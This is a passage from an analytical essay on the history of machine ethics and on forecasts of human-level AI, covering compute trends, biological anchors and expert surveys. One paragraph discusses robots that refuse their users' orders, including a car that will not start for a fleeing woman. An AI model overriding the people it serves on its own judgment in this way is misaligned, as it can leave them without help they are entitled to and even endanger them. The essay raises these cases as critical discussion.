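| 2006 | A full year | 2031 | 12% |
| 2006 | Half a year | 2041 | 32% |
| 2006 | Nothing | 2051 | 52% |
| 2026 | (no early work) | 2051 | 52% |

Ng's position is right if early work is worth nothing, because starting in 2006 would have no advantage. It is also nearly right if the research is quick. A five-year project begun in 2026 would finish in 2031, so an earlier start could reduce the risk by 12 points at most. But if the research is slow and early work is worth even half as much as later work, waiting raises the risk considerably. Whether the machines are expected soon makes surprisingly little difference.

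The value of early work is hard to judge because it depends partly on luck. In 1998 Bostrom backed the wrong learning method, and a research programme built around his choice would have lost much of its value. The machine ethicists of the time tried several approaches. Allen and colleagues describe four projects from a then-recent symposium. One researcher used a set of duties that can outweigh one another, another used the logic of obligation, and a third developed a tool for analysing rules case by case. The fourth project trained a neural network to evaluate ethical decisions. Today's language models are also neural networks, so at least one of the four projects involved roughly the right kind of machine.

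### Foreseeable technology

Patrick Hew gave a reason to think that artificial moral agents were a long way off. In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015), the open-access version of a 2014 article, he argued that an artificial agent deserves moral praise only if humans outside it supply neither all of its rules for behaviour nor all of the mechanism that provides those rules.

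An ordinary program fails the condition because programmers write its rules. A program that learns can still fail the second part because people design the learning process, even though nobody writes the rules it ends up with. Hew thought that a machine able to meet the condition would be a substantial departure from existing technology and theory, and called it "a low prospect". He concluded that until somebody builds one, humans will bear all the responsibility for what machines do.

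Children can pass Hew's test, because adults teach them rules but do not design their capacity to learn. However, the test makes moral standing depend on where an ability came from, though arguably it should depend on what the agent can do now. Bostrom's simulated brain is an awkward case for the test, because engineers would have built every part of it, yet it would reason just as the original person did. It seems strange to praise the person but not the simulation for the same generous decision.

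Hew's claim is also limited to agents that can earn praise and take responsibility, so it does not rule out a program that weighs ethical considerations without deserving any credit. The claim covers only what was foreseeable in 2014. His conclusion gives little reason to put off the discussion, because if humans keep full responsibility, somebody has to work out whether it falls on the designer, the owner or the user.

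Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that machines that infer their principles from the bottom up cannot be moral agents. He relies on Turing's proof that no single program can examine every other program and always determine correctly whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Passamonti expresses moral problems as questions for an algorithm, then argues that this "halting problem" puts moral reasoning beyond such machines.

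If the argument from the halting problem works, it rules out artificial moral agents at any date. But Turing's theorem excludes only a method that succeeds in every case, and a program may do well in most cases without one. Nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem in general, and we still regard them as moral agents. Anyone who makes this argument therefore has to explain how human moral reasoning avoids a limit that machines cannot.

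### Whether anyone should build them

Other critics were less interested in feasibility. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. Two years later, she and Keith Miller recommended designing technology so that responsibility stays "tethered to humans". Also in 2008, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson answered the question of whether robots should be slaves, which the Roadmap had put off in 2006. She thought that robots should remain in people's service, like slaves, and that designers should avoid making them moral agents. She assumed that people would own robots and so would be responsible for their existence and abilities.

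van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, summarise these positions and add an attack on the reasons that machine ethicists give for their work. They begin with the claim that moral machines are inevitable. A robot may well find itself in a situation where lives are at stake, they reply, but it does not follow that anyone must give it a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs to be safe and well trained, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics. A program called Corti listens to emergency calls and tells the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. Corti works on matters of life and death, yet the operator still makes the decision.

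Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make a similar point about preventing harm. Lawn mowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people normally keep chainsaws out of nurseries. If the aim is to stop robots hurting anyone, they think engineers should talk about safe robots and drop the word "moral", because it may lead users to believe the machine cares about them.

Allen, Wallach and Smit argued that complex machines need ethics of their own because nobody can predict what they will do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such machines operate. They give the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its designers may not know its next move, but this harms nobody because the program can only play Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also see a contradiction in claiming both that machines need ethics because they are unpredictable and that ethics will make the public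 trust them.

Some of their best examples concern robots that refuse orders. An old man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine, and it is not obvious whether a good robot would bring it. In a more serious case, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and will not start, so a rule that is usually right could lead to her death.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins concluded that machine ethicists had not justified building artificial moral agents. They called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, which would give academics time to study the issues. They wanted the discussion to happen before the products were sold, which is almost the opposite of thinking the subject premature.

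In the replies collected by Poulsen and colleagues, machine ethicists disagreed with one another nearly as much as with their critics. Susan and Michael Anderson denied having said that moral machines were inevitable. They thought autonomous machines would inevitably do things that matter ethically, which creates a need for machine ethics. They preferred to keep a human in charge where people dispute the ethics, and they wanted a machine's designers to take the blame for its bad behaviour.

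Fabio Fossa gave the best answer to the Corti example. He argued that if a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, giving the whole task to an autonomous machine also gives the machine the moral role. Corti avoids this only because it advises a person who makes the decision. Ben Byford pointed out that this arrangement is often too slow. Passengers in a self-driving car may not stay alert enough to take over in an emergency, and a car that waits for them could be more dangerous than one that never waits.

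Adam Poulsen defended moral reasoning in care robots, which could use it to adapt to each patient's values within limits fixed beforehand. He saw no need for it in a surgical robot, where an unexpected ethical decision might injure the patient. Alan Winfield, who builds ethical robots for experiments, was sceptical about using them in the real world, so he could presumably have accepted a ban on selling them without changing much in his research.

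Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose restricting a machine's surroundings. This works well for a program that plays Go, but less well for machines that people want because they can go anywhere and do many kinds of task. The independent agent that Bostrom described in 2000 would be such a machine, and confining it to one narrow setting would remove most of its value.

### Fifty ethicists

Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues (2021), in *Perspectives about artificial moral agents*, tried to find out how scholars' opinions on these questions were related. They collected 203 statements from academic and popular articles and reduced them to 45. Between June and December 2020 they invited 277 people who had published on the ethics of AI to take part, and 50 (about 18 per cent) completed the task.

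The researchers used Q-methodology, a technique for identifying shared points of view. Each participant sorted all 45 statements into columns numbered from −5 (strongest disagreement) to +5 (strongest agreement). Each column held a fixed number of statements, with only three in the column at each end. The researchers then used statistical analysis to find participants who had sorted the statements in similar ways, and settled on five groups. For each group they calculated a typical sorting, which they called a perspective.

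Four of the statements bear directly on the predictions discussed here:

- Statement 2: advances in AI make autonomous machines capable of ethical reasoning unavoidable.
- Statement 3: machines will inevitably become full ethical agents.
- Statement 37: some artificial systems may reach a degree of agency that makes it inadequate to understand them as simple tools.
- Statement 42: there is a long way to go before artificial agents can replace human judgement in difficult, surprising or ambiguous moral situations.

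The online supplement, *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents*, contains the scores.

| Perspective | Main idea | 2 | 3 | 37 | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machine ethics: the way forward | AMAs are coming and will help people understand morality | +5 | 0 | +4 | +1 |
| 2. Ethical verification | Checking that machines are transparent, accountable and predictable is enough | −4 | −5 | +2 | +5 |
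| 3. Morally uncertain machines | Machines need human values, and doubts about morality, or they could threaten humanity | +1 | 0 | +2 | +3 |
| 4. Human exceptionalism | Machines cannot make moral judgements | −3 | −5 | +2 | +5 |
| 5. Machine objectivism | Logical machines will be better moral agents than people | −2 | −1 | +2 | +1 |

Statement 42, which comes closest to the view that AMAs are a distant prospect, falls on the side of agreement in all five perspectives. So does statement 37, which resembles Bostrom's warning against thinking of intelligent machines as mere tools. It scores +2 even in the perspective on which machines cannot be moral. People can evidently expect machines to become more than tools while thinking that they have a long way to go as moral judges.

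The perspectives differ most over what is inevitable. In the first, the arrival of machines that can reason about ethics has the highest score, but the claim that they will inevitably become full ethical agents scores only 0. One participant in that group said a full ethical agent would require artificial general intelligence, which could well come but was not inevitable.

A participant in the second group argued for other priorities, much as the Roadmap had. This scholar had come to believe that morally competent agents were far off, and that threats to privacy, security and transparency were "far more pressing, morally speaking". Another member of the group expected it to take many decades to close the gap between existing machines and human judgement.

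Martinho and colleagues warn that the size of a group in a study like this does not reflect its size in the population. Thirteen participants defined the first perspective, which does not show that 26 per cent of AI ethicists hold it. The researchers chose whom to invite, and fewer than one in five of those invited finished. Scholars with strong opinions may have been more willing to spend time on a long survey. This would badly distort an estimate of how common each view is, but it matters little for discovering which views exist, which is the purpose of the method.

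Each score shows only where a statement stands in relation to the other 44, so a 0 may mean indifference or simply that the participants felt more strongly about other statements. The five perspectives do not cover everyone, since eight of the 50 participants did not help to define any of them. At least one score was a mistake, as a participant placed a statement about AI as an existential threat at −5 and then commented that it should have been +5.

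The article's discussion of the future is less careful than its method. It says that AMAs "may be our moral teachers or our destroyers" and cites seven works together, without indicating which support which possibility. They include Bostrom's 1998 paper on superintelligence, a survey of expert opinion by Müller and Bostrom, a chapter by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and two items featuring Russell, one of them his 2019 essay. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's work is about responses to catastrophic risk, and Fossa's is about whether AMAs are moral mentors or sensible tools. Judging by the titles, only Fossa's has much to do with moral teachers. The article cites two other authors, Hunyadi and Köse, for the view that fears of unethical machines are speculation.

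Martinho and colleagues also describe AMAs as "by and large objectively unattainable", on the grounds that future advances are unknowable. If so, nobody can be sure that AMAs are unattainable. The same article names two AMAs that researchers had already built and tested, including GenEth, a program that learns ethical principles from examples of dilemmas. Its definition of AMAs covers both a modest laboratory program and a machine that could replace a human judge. In 2021 Martinho and colleagues could say that AMAs existed only in laboratories. Five years later, Aijaz's *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) assumed that such systems existed and proposed a framework for challenging their moral judgements.

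## Whether computing power can date human-level AI

Anyone deciding when to start work on moral machines needs some idea of when intelligent machines will arrive. Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom all based their dates on the growth of computing power, assuming that human-level AI would become possible around the time computers matched the brain. Enough time has passed to check whether the hardware arrived when they expected and whether slow hardware was what had limited AI.

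### The supercomputer record

The TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, has appeared twice a year since 1993. In November 2004 the leader was IBM's BlueGene/L, with 7.1 × 10¹³ operations per second, according to Network Computing's *Top Supercomputers Revealed* (2005). IBM then doubled the machine's size, and TOP500's *June 2005* (2005) gives its new speed as 1.37 × 10¹⁴. The fastest computer had passed the lower estimate of the brain's power near the start of Bostrom's window of 2004 to 2008. BlueGene/L belonged to the American nuclear weapons programme. In November 2005 it was still the only computer above 10¹⁴, according to TOP500 (2005).

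According to Scientific Computing World, China's Sunway TaihuLight came close to the upper estimate in June 2016, at 9.3 × 10¹⁶. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, reached 1.22 × 10¹⁷ on TOP500's *June 2018* (2018), and ServerWatch (2018) describes it as the first system past 10¹⁷. Bostrom had expected computers to reach the upper estimate between 2015 and 2024. His later article said "before 2019", which was also right, though two errors cancelled out. He started from a speed that IBM failed to reach in 2005, then assumed slower growth than actually occurred.

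The record supercomputer speed doubled about every 15 months from December 1997 to June 2018, midway between Bostrom's two rates. The Chinese machine LineShine took first place in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) list with 2.2 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second, so growth since Summit in June 2018 has slowed to one doubling every 23 months.

Bigger machines, as well as better chips, account for much of the increase in these records. LineShine is about 16,000 times as fast as BlueGene/L was in June 2005, but it draws 59 times as much electricity, so it does only about 270 times as much computing per watt. Bostrom anticipated this problem in his postscript of August 2000, where he wrote that forecasters should ask how much computing a fixed sum, such as $100 million, would buy.

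Moravec and Kurzweil both forecast how much computing power a given sum would buy. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, says that an Nvidia V100, a chip used for AI, costs about $10,000 and performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Moravec had predicted in the 1980s that $10,000 would buy 10¹³ by 2020 or 2030, so he was too cautious. The AI theorist Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), cites a 2001 calculation in which Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach 2 × 10¹⁶, his estimate of the brain's capacity, in 2023. This was too optimistic, because at the V100's price $1,000 bought only about 10¹³ in 2020, and reaching his figure by 2023 would have taken eleven doublings in three years. The shortfall almost disappears if Kurzweil was right that a good program needs only a thousandth of the brain's theoretical capacity.

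| Forecast | Target (ops) | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10¹² in a supercomputer | Late 1990s | 1.5 × 10¹² by December 1997 |
| Bostrom, lower estimate | 10¹⁴ in a supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | By June 2005 |
| Bostrom, upper estimate | 10¹⁷ in a supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | By June 2018 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ for $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | About 10¹⁴ in 2020 |
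| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | 2023 | About 10¹³ in 2020 |

### What counts as an operation

The comparison is less exact than it looks in the table, because the forecasters and the TOP500 counted different things. Moravec counted computer instructions, and Bostrom counted the bits that cross the brain's synapses. The TOP500 ranks computers by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic operations on numbers stored to about sixteen digits. Nobody has established how many FLOP are equivalent to one of Bostrom's operations.

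Even a single machine's measured speed depends on the benchmark. LineShine reaches 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on the equations, but TOP500 also reports 7.9 × 10¹⁸ on a version that allows less precise arithmetic and only 2.2 × 10¹⁶ on a benchmark that depends more on moving data. LineShine leads the world on that last benchmark, so by this measure no computer on the list has yet reached 10¹⁷, two years after Bostrom's window closed.

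The same is true of the V100. Summit contained 26,136 of them, and dividing its speed by that number gives less than 5 × 10¹² each, a twentieth of the figure in the table. AI programs tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so the higher figure is probably fairer here. Bostrom's hardware forecast was good on the usual benchmark, but nobody can say when a computer matched the brain, because the comparison of their computing power is uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

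### The method that worked

Bostrom expected the software to come from neuroscience, and guessed that researchers would know the brain's basic learning principles by 2012. They did not know them by then, and AI advanced through backpropagation, which he had largely dismissed.

The method starts from the error in a network's output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. The program then changes every connection slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for millions of examples. One backward pass adjusts all the connections and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once, however large the network is.

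Backpropagation had trouble with networks of many layers, because the error signal tended to shrink away or grow out of control as it passed back through them. Yudkowsky traces the deep-learning revolution to 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov published a way to train the layers separately before training the whole network, which gave it a better starting point. Slow computers were the other obstacle. Dettmers (2015) writes that sound ideas from the 1990s were unworkable until researchers began using graphics processors, and that progress was then rapid. In 2012, the year of Bostrom's guess, a network called AlexNet used backpropagation and graphics processors to beat its rivals easily at recognising objects in photographs.

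Bostrom's second objection was that backpropagation needs a correct answer for every output, and he could not see where those answers would come from outside narrow tasks. Language models avoid this problem by predicting the next piece of a text. The text itself contains the answer, so nobody has to write one, and much of what people have written can serve as training material.

This history supports Moravec's view better than Bostrom's. Moravec argued that AI improves at the pace of the computers available to researchers, and deep learning fits that description well. But progress also required new ideas, and no one in 1998 could have predicted from processor speeds that the old method would work once researchers had those ideas.

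### The cost of training

The forecasters estimated how fast a computer must be to run a human-level mind, but gave much less attention to how much computing it would take to produce one. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is usually far larger than the number needed to use the model afterwards. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier, which uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program AlphaGo, played about five million games against itself during training.

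Training time is the total number of operations divided by the computer's speed. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020, and the computing available for the largest runs has since grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a run would reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations around the start of 2027.

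| Training run | On a computer of 10¹⁴ ops | On a computer of 10¹⁷ ops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 10²³ operations | 32 years | 12 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 160,000 years | 160 years |

A laboratory with a computer as fast as Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain could therefore run a human-level program if it already had one, but it could not train a model of the larger size until the 2180s.

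People also take a long time to train. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so by Bostrom's two estimates a thirty-year-old's brain has performed between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations. GPT-3's training matched the lower figure, but GPT-3 lacked the abilities of an educated adult, so equal amounts of computing evidently do not produce equal ability. One reason may be that evolution has already shaped a baby's brain, and the thirty-year figure does not count that process.

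AI companies solved the problem of speed by buying huge numbers of chips. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the two largest AI sites it tracks together have the computing power of 2.1 million H100s, a more recent Nvidia chip. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At full speed, the two sites could do about 2 × 10²¹ such operations a second, 20,000 times Bostrom's upper estimate, and would finish the larger run in three days.

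Bostrom had expected AI laboratories to get brain-scale machines up to ten years after the owners of the best supercomputers did, or sooner if funders came to appreciate what AI could do. Funders came to value AI so highly that AI laboratories moved ahead of the supercomputer owners. Only 27 new machines joined the TOP500 in November 2026, the fewest in its history, and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) explains that the new hardware is going to AI data centres instead. The TOP500 confirmed Bostrom's forecast, but it no longer shows how much computing power AI developers have.

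### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

In 2020 Open Philanthropy tried to fix the old method by accounting for the computation needed to train an AI system. It started with a new estimate of the brain's computing power by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher on its staff, who consulted more than 30 experts.

Carlsmith gave most weight to counting what neurons and synapses do, as Bostrom had for his upper estimate, and found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would be enough. He gave less weight to Moravec's method of scaling up from a well-understood part such as the retina, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain.

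Carlsmith also used physics to set an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. This limit applies to computers only if they can do the brain's work with about one operation for each bit erased, and he did not think the argument conclusive.

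He concluded that 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, and that there was less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10²¹. His plausible range was slightly wider than Bostrom's, even after two more decades of neuroscience. His estimates applied only if somebody already had the right software and if memory and data connections did not slow the processor down. He warned that even if his best guesses were right, AI as capable as the brain might not come soon.

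### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimate to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning roughly AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how large an artificial network would have to be to do what a brain does and how many examples it would need, and from these calculated how many operations its training would take. She then projected when somebody could afford to run that many operations.

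Nobody knew how much computing was needed, so she combined several guesses, which she called biological anchors. Some differed in how far ahead the machine must learn to plan, from seconds to years, because longer tasks require more computing for each lesson. The highest was the computing done by all animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), her report gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

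What developers can afford depends on their spending, on the price of computing and on how efficiently their methods use it. The product of these is called effective compute. If it grows by a factor *g* each year and must become 10ᴺ times larger, the wait is

*N* / log₁₀ *g* years.

Alexander estimates that the computing power available in 2020 was about twelve powers of ten short of what is needed. At the 3.6-fold annual growth he attributes to Cotra's forecast, closing that gap would take 22 years. A tenfold error in the estimate for the brain would change the answer by less than two years, but an error in the growth rate, *g*, could change it much more.

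### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been arguing about AI forecasts since his teens, thought the approach hopeless. He wrote his criticism as an imaginary dialogue in which he makes much the same objection to Moravec, Kurzweil and finally Open Philanthropy.

In Yudkowsky's view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires given that knowledge. Only the available computing power can be graphed neatly. The requirement keeps falling as knowledge grows, by an amount nobody can measure, and the human brain is a single data point about how evolution solved the problem. Moravec's careful work on the retina therefore did not settle the date.

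He compared the method to predicting AI from electricity use. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use power so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently. He also thought that if matching an animal's computing power were nearly enough to match its abilities, the supercomputers of the day should have been better at moving and seeing the way spiders do.

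The comparison between computing power and electricity is clever but goes too far. More computing power has made neural networks more capable over a very wide range, whereas using more electricity to run the same program does not improve it. Computing power is therefore relevant to dating human-level AI, even if the brain is a poor guide to how much AI needs.

Yudkowsky's objection to how Cotra accounted for better methods is stronger. She assumed that improvements would halve the computing needed for a fixed task every two to three years. He argued that the same rate, applied to the past, implies that a team using the methods of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with only eight to sixteen times AlphaGo's computing power. That is very hard to believe, since researchers in 2006 were only starting to train networks with several layers. A new method can make a task possible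 that no affordable amount of computing would have achieved with the old one.

Some of Yudkowsky's history is less reliable. He notes that the forecast was for thirty years ahead and credits Charles Platt with a law that AI forecasts always are. But Vinge reported Platt as saying only that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Yudkowsky's fictional Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010, but the real Moravec said he expected to wait for a $10,000 computer in 2020 or 2030. Yudkowsky also writes that supercomputers reached 10¹³ in 2008, but the ten fastest had all exceeded that by June 2005. To his credit, he includes his own failed 1999 forecast that a self-improving AI would probably surpass humanity in 2020.

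Defenders of Cotra's report replied that she was trying to bound the date, without assuming that developers would build AI in the way she described. If a known but wasteful method would become affordable by the 2050s, and people kept looking for cheaper ones, then AI should arrive by then or earlier. This use of the calculation is reasonable, but it works only if the wasteful method would succeed. It also makes the median of 2052 a poor best guess, because AI would probably arrive before the date by which it should have arrived.

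### The forecast six years later

By February 2026 there was enough data to check Cotra's assumptions. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander drew on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, which compared Epoch's measurements with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who had updated her model in 2023. Both forecasters had been close on spending and the price of computing. They had expected better methods to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured figure was about 3. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they had expected.

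That shortens the wait over twelve powers of ten from 22 years to 12. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the estimated date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had based her figure mainly on a study which found that researchers needed 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012 to match AlexNet's performance, so the requirement had halved about every sixteen months. She assumed slower progress because a general system might have to improve at many things at once. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard problems than on easy ones, and AlexNet's task was easy by 2019. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

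Alexander thought Yudkowsky was partly right. Yudkowsky had expected that a new approach might replace deep learning, but none had, and progress had been steady enough to measure in effective compute. Alexander agreed with him, however, that the 2050s were too late a date for human-level AI.

This is a little generous to the model. Alexander judges 2030 a better answer because it agrees with what informed people now expect, and they may be wrong too. Nobody could have looked up the crucial rate in 2020, either. It measures how fast researchers' knowledge improved, which Yudkowsky said nobody could graph in advance. Since the model needs that rate filled in afterwards to be right, it explains past progress better than it predicted it.

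Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also criticised Cotra's report but, unlike Yudkowsky, accepted its general approach. He thought she was overconfident because she treated the rate of progress in methods as a single number when she should have used a range. A wide enough range would have made an early date much less surprising than in her report, which gave it a chance of under 10 per cent.

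### What a correct hardware forecast shows

The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹² operations per second in the 1990s, 10¹⁴ in 2005 and 10¹⁷ in 2018. Each figure is someone's estimate of the human brain's computing power, but nobody created a human-level mind with any of those machines when it arrived. Predicting hardware correctly is therefore not enough to date human-level AI, and Bostrom's success in predicting supercomputer speeds is no reason to trust his guess about neuroscience.

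The amount of computation needed to train GPT-3 supports Bostrom's view that the pioneers' computers were too weak. At 10⁶ operations per second, the speed he gives for those computers, the training would have taken about three billion years. Even the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 would have needed 2,100 years.

A hardware forecast can give the earliest date at which a given method could produce human-level AI. A better method makes that date earlier, so McCarthy may still have been right that the computers of his time were fast enough, given the right ideas, though nobody has yet found such ideas.

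## What experts expected and how reliable such forecasts are

Hardware trends could not fix a date for human-level AI, so both sides also appealed to expert opinion. Bostrom cited surveys in which the typical researcher gave human-level machines an even chance of arriving by about the middle of the century. Sceptics preferred a 2016 poll in which most researchers said superintelligence was more than 25 years away or ruled it out. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the pollsters asked different people different questions.

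### Conference polls and the AAAI panel

In 2006 Dartmouth College held the AI@50 conference to mark fifty years since the summer workshop that gave the field its name. The organisers asked participants how soon computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one per cent said it would take more than fifty years, another 41 per cent said it would never happen, and the remaining 18 per cent expected it by 2056.

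The question's phrase "every aspect" set a high bar. A participant who took it literally could answer "never" because they thought machines would never feel bored or homesick, and still expect machines to be able to do any job soon.

Two years later Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI researchers, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Their interim report recorded general scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. They still wanted more research on how to predict and check what complex systems would do. The panel gave no dates or probabilities, and its members could doubt an intelligence explosion and still expect human-level machines.

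Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel found a more hopeful group when they questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their 2011 article reported that most of them expected human-level AI within the coming decades, though they disagreed strongly about the order and timing of the steps towards it. The sample was small and probably skewed towards optimists, since people who consider AGI hopeless rarely make a career of it.

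### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013 to see how much the choice of experts affected the answers. The groups were attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 (31 per cent) replied.

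In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, first published years earlier, Müller and Bostrom (2025) defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents when the chance of such a machine existing would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, if science continued without serious disruption. The median answer was 2040 to 2050 for a 50 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow in less than thirty years, and thought there was about a one in three chance that it would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

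The range of 2040 to 2050 runs from the median for all respondents to the median for the hundred most cited authors. Only 29 of those authors replied, compared with 72 people from the AGI conferences, so the conference enthusiasts had more influence on the overall median. But the ten-year gap between the two medians is small compared with the 35 years between the dates given for an even chance and for a 90 per cent chance.

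### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, who ran the research institute that Paul Allen had founded, thought Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In 2016 he sent Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to 193 Fellows of the AAAI, a title the society gives to leading researchers, and asked when they thought it would arrive. He received 80 replies. In MIT Technology Review he presented the answers as evidence that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat.

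BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reports that about 25 per cent of respondents thought superintelligence would never happen, and 92 per cent thought it was beyond the foreseeable horizon. Some respondents added comments, and one called Bostrom "a professional scare monger".

Etzioni used "beyond the foreseeable horizon" to cover two answers, "never" and "more than 25 years". Of the respondents, 25 per cent chose "never" and about two-thirds chose "more than 25 years". The latter was the longest wait Etzioni offered, so it included both the respondent who commented "Centuries most likely" and anyone who expected superintelligence in 2042.

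Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. A researcher who expects it in thirty years may be very worried about it now.

Bostrom's statements about timing were cautious, so he would probably have had to choose "more than 25 years" himself. Müller and Bostrom's respondents also expected superintelligence some time after human-level machines, which for most of them meant after 2041. But a quarter of the distinguished group polled thought superintelligence would never come, which is a real disagreement with Bostrom.

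Later surveys asked about danger directly. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, researchers who answered in 2024 gave a median 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. In another survey, of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Portfolio rightly sees no contradiction, since a person can take a remote disaster seriously and still worry more about everyday problems. Etzioni was therefore wrong to read his poll as showing that experts saw no threat, though few of them seem to regard existential risk as the most pressing problem.

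### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of surveys. Since 2016, it has put the same main questions to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the fourth round, which researchers answered in December 2024.

| Answers given | Researchers included | Response rate | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every occupation |
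|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The fourth column concerns high-level machine intelligence. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, this exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom had used almost the same name for a machine that only needed to match a typical person in most professions. The AI Impacts respondents of 2024 therefore gave about the same date as Müller and Bostrom's respondents, but for a much harder achievement.

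In these surveys, the expected date of intelligent machines has moved earlier, whereas Bostrom once complained that it recedes by a year every year. In 2016 respondents expected to wait 45 years, and in 2024 they expected to wait 18, a drop of 27 years over eight years. Most of the change is recent. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the wait had fallen by only about eight years since 2016, six of which came from the passage of time. The expected date then moved twelve years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between them.

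AI Impacts gets these dates by fitting a curve to each respondent's answers to show how the probability rises over time, then averaging the curves and finding the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. Such a date can hide complete disagreement. If half the respondents were certain that machines would reach the human level by 2040, and the other half were certain that they never would, the average would reach 50 per cent in 2040 even though nobody had given a probability of 50 per cent.

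AI Impacts published the December 2024 answers 21 months later. The answers show what researchers expected before the AI models of 2025 and 2026 existed.

### Every task and every occupation

In the last two columns of the table, respondents in 2023 put the date for occupations 69 years after the date for tasks, and respondents in 2024 put it 56 years after. Logically, the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation.

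AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so the answers could differ without anyone contradicting themselves. It asked the second group about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before asking about all jobs. Thinking about a surgeon's work may remind people how much a machine would have to do, whereas "every task" is abstract and easy to underestimate. According to Portfolio, Grace's team doesn't know why the gap is so large but thinks the different definitions and wording explain part of it.

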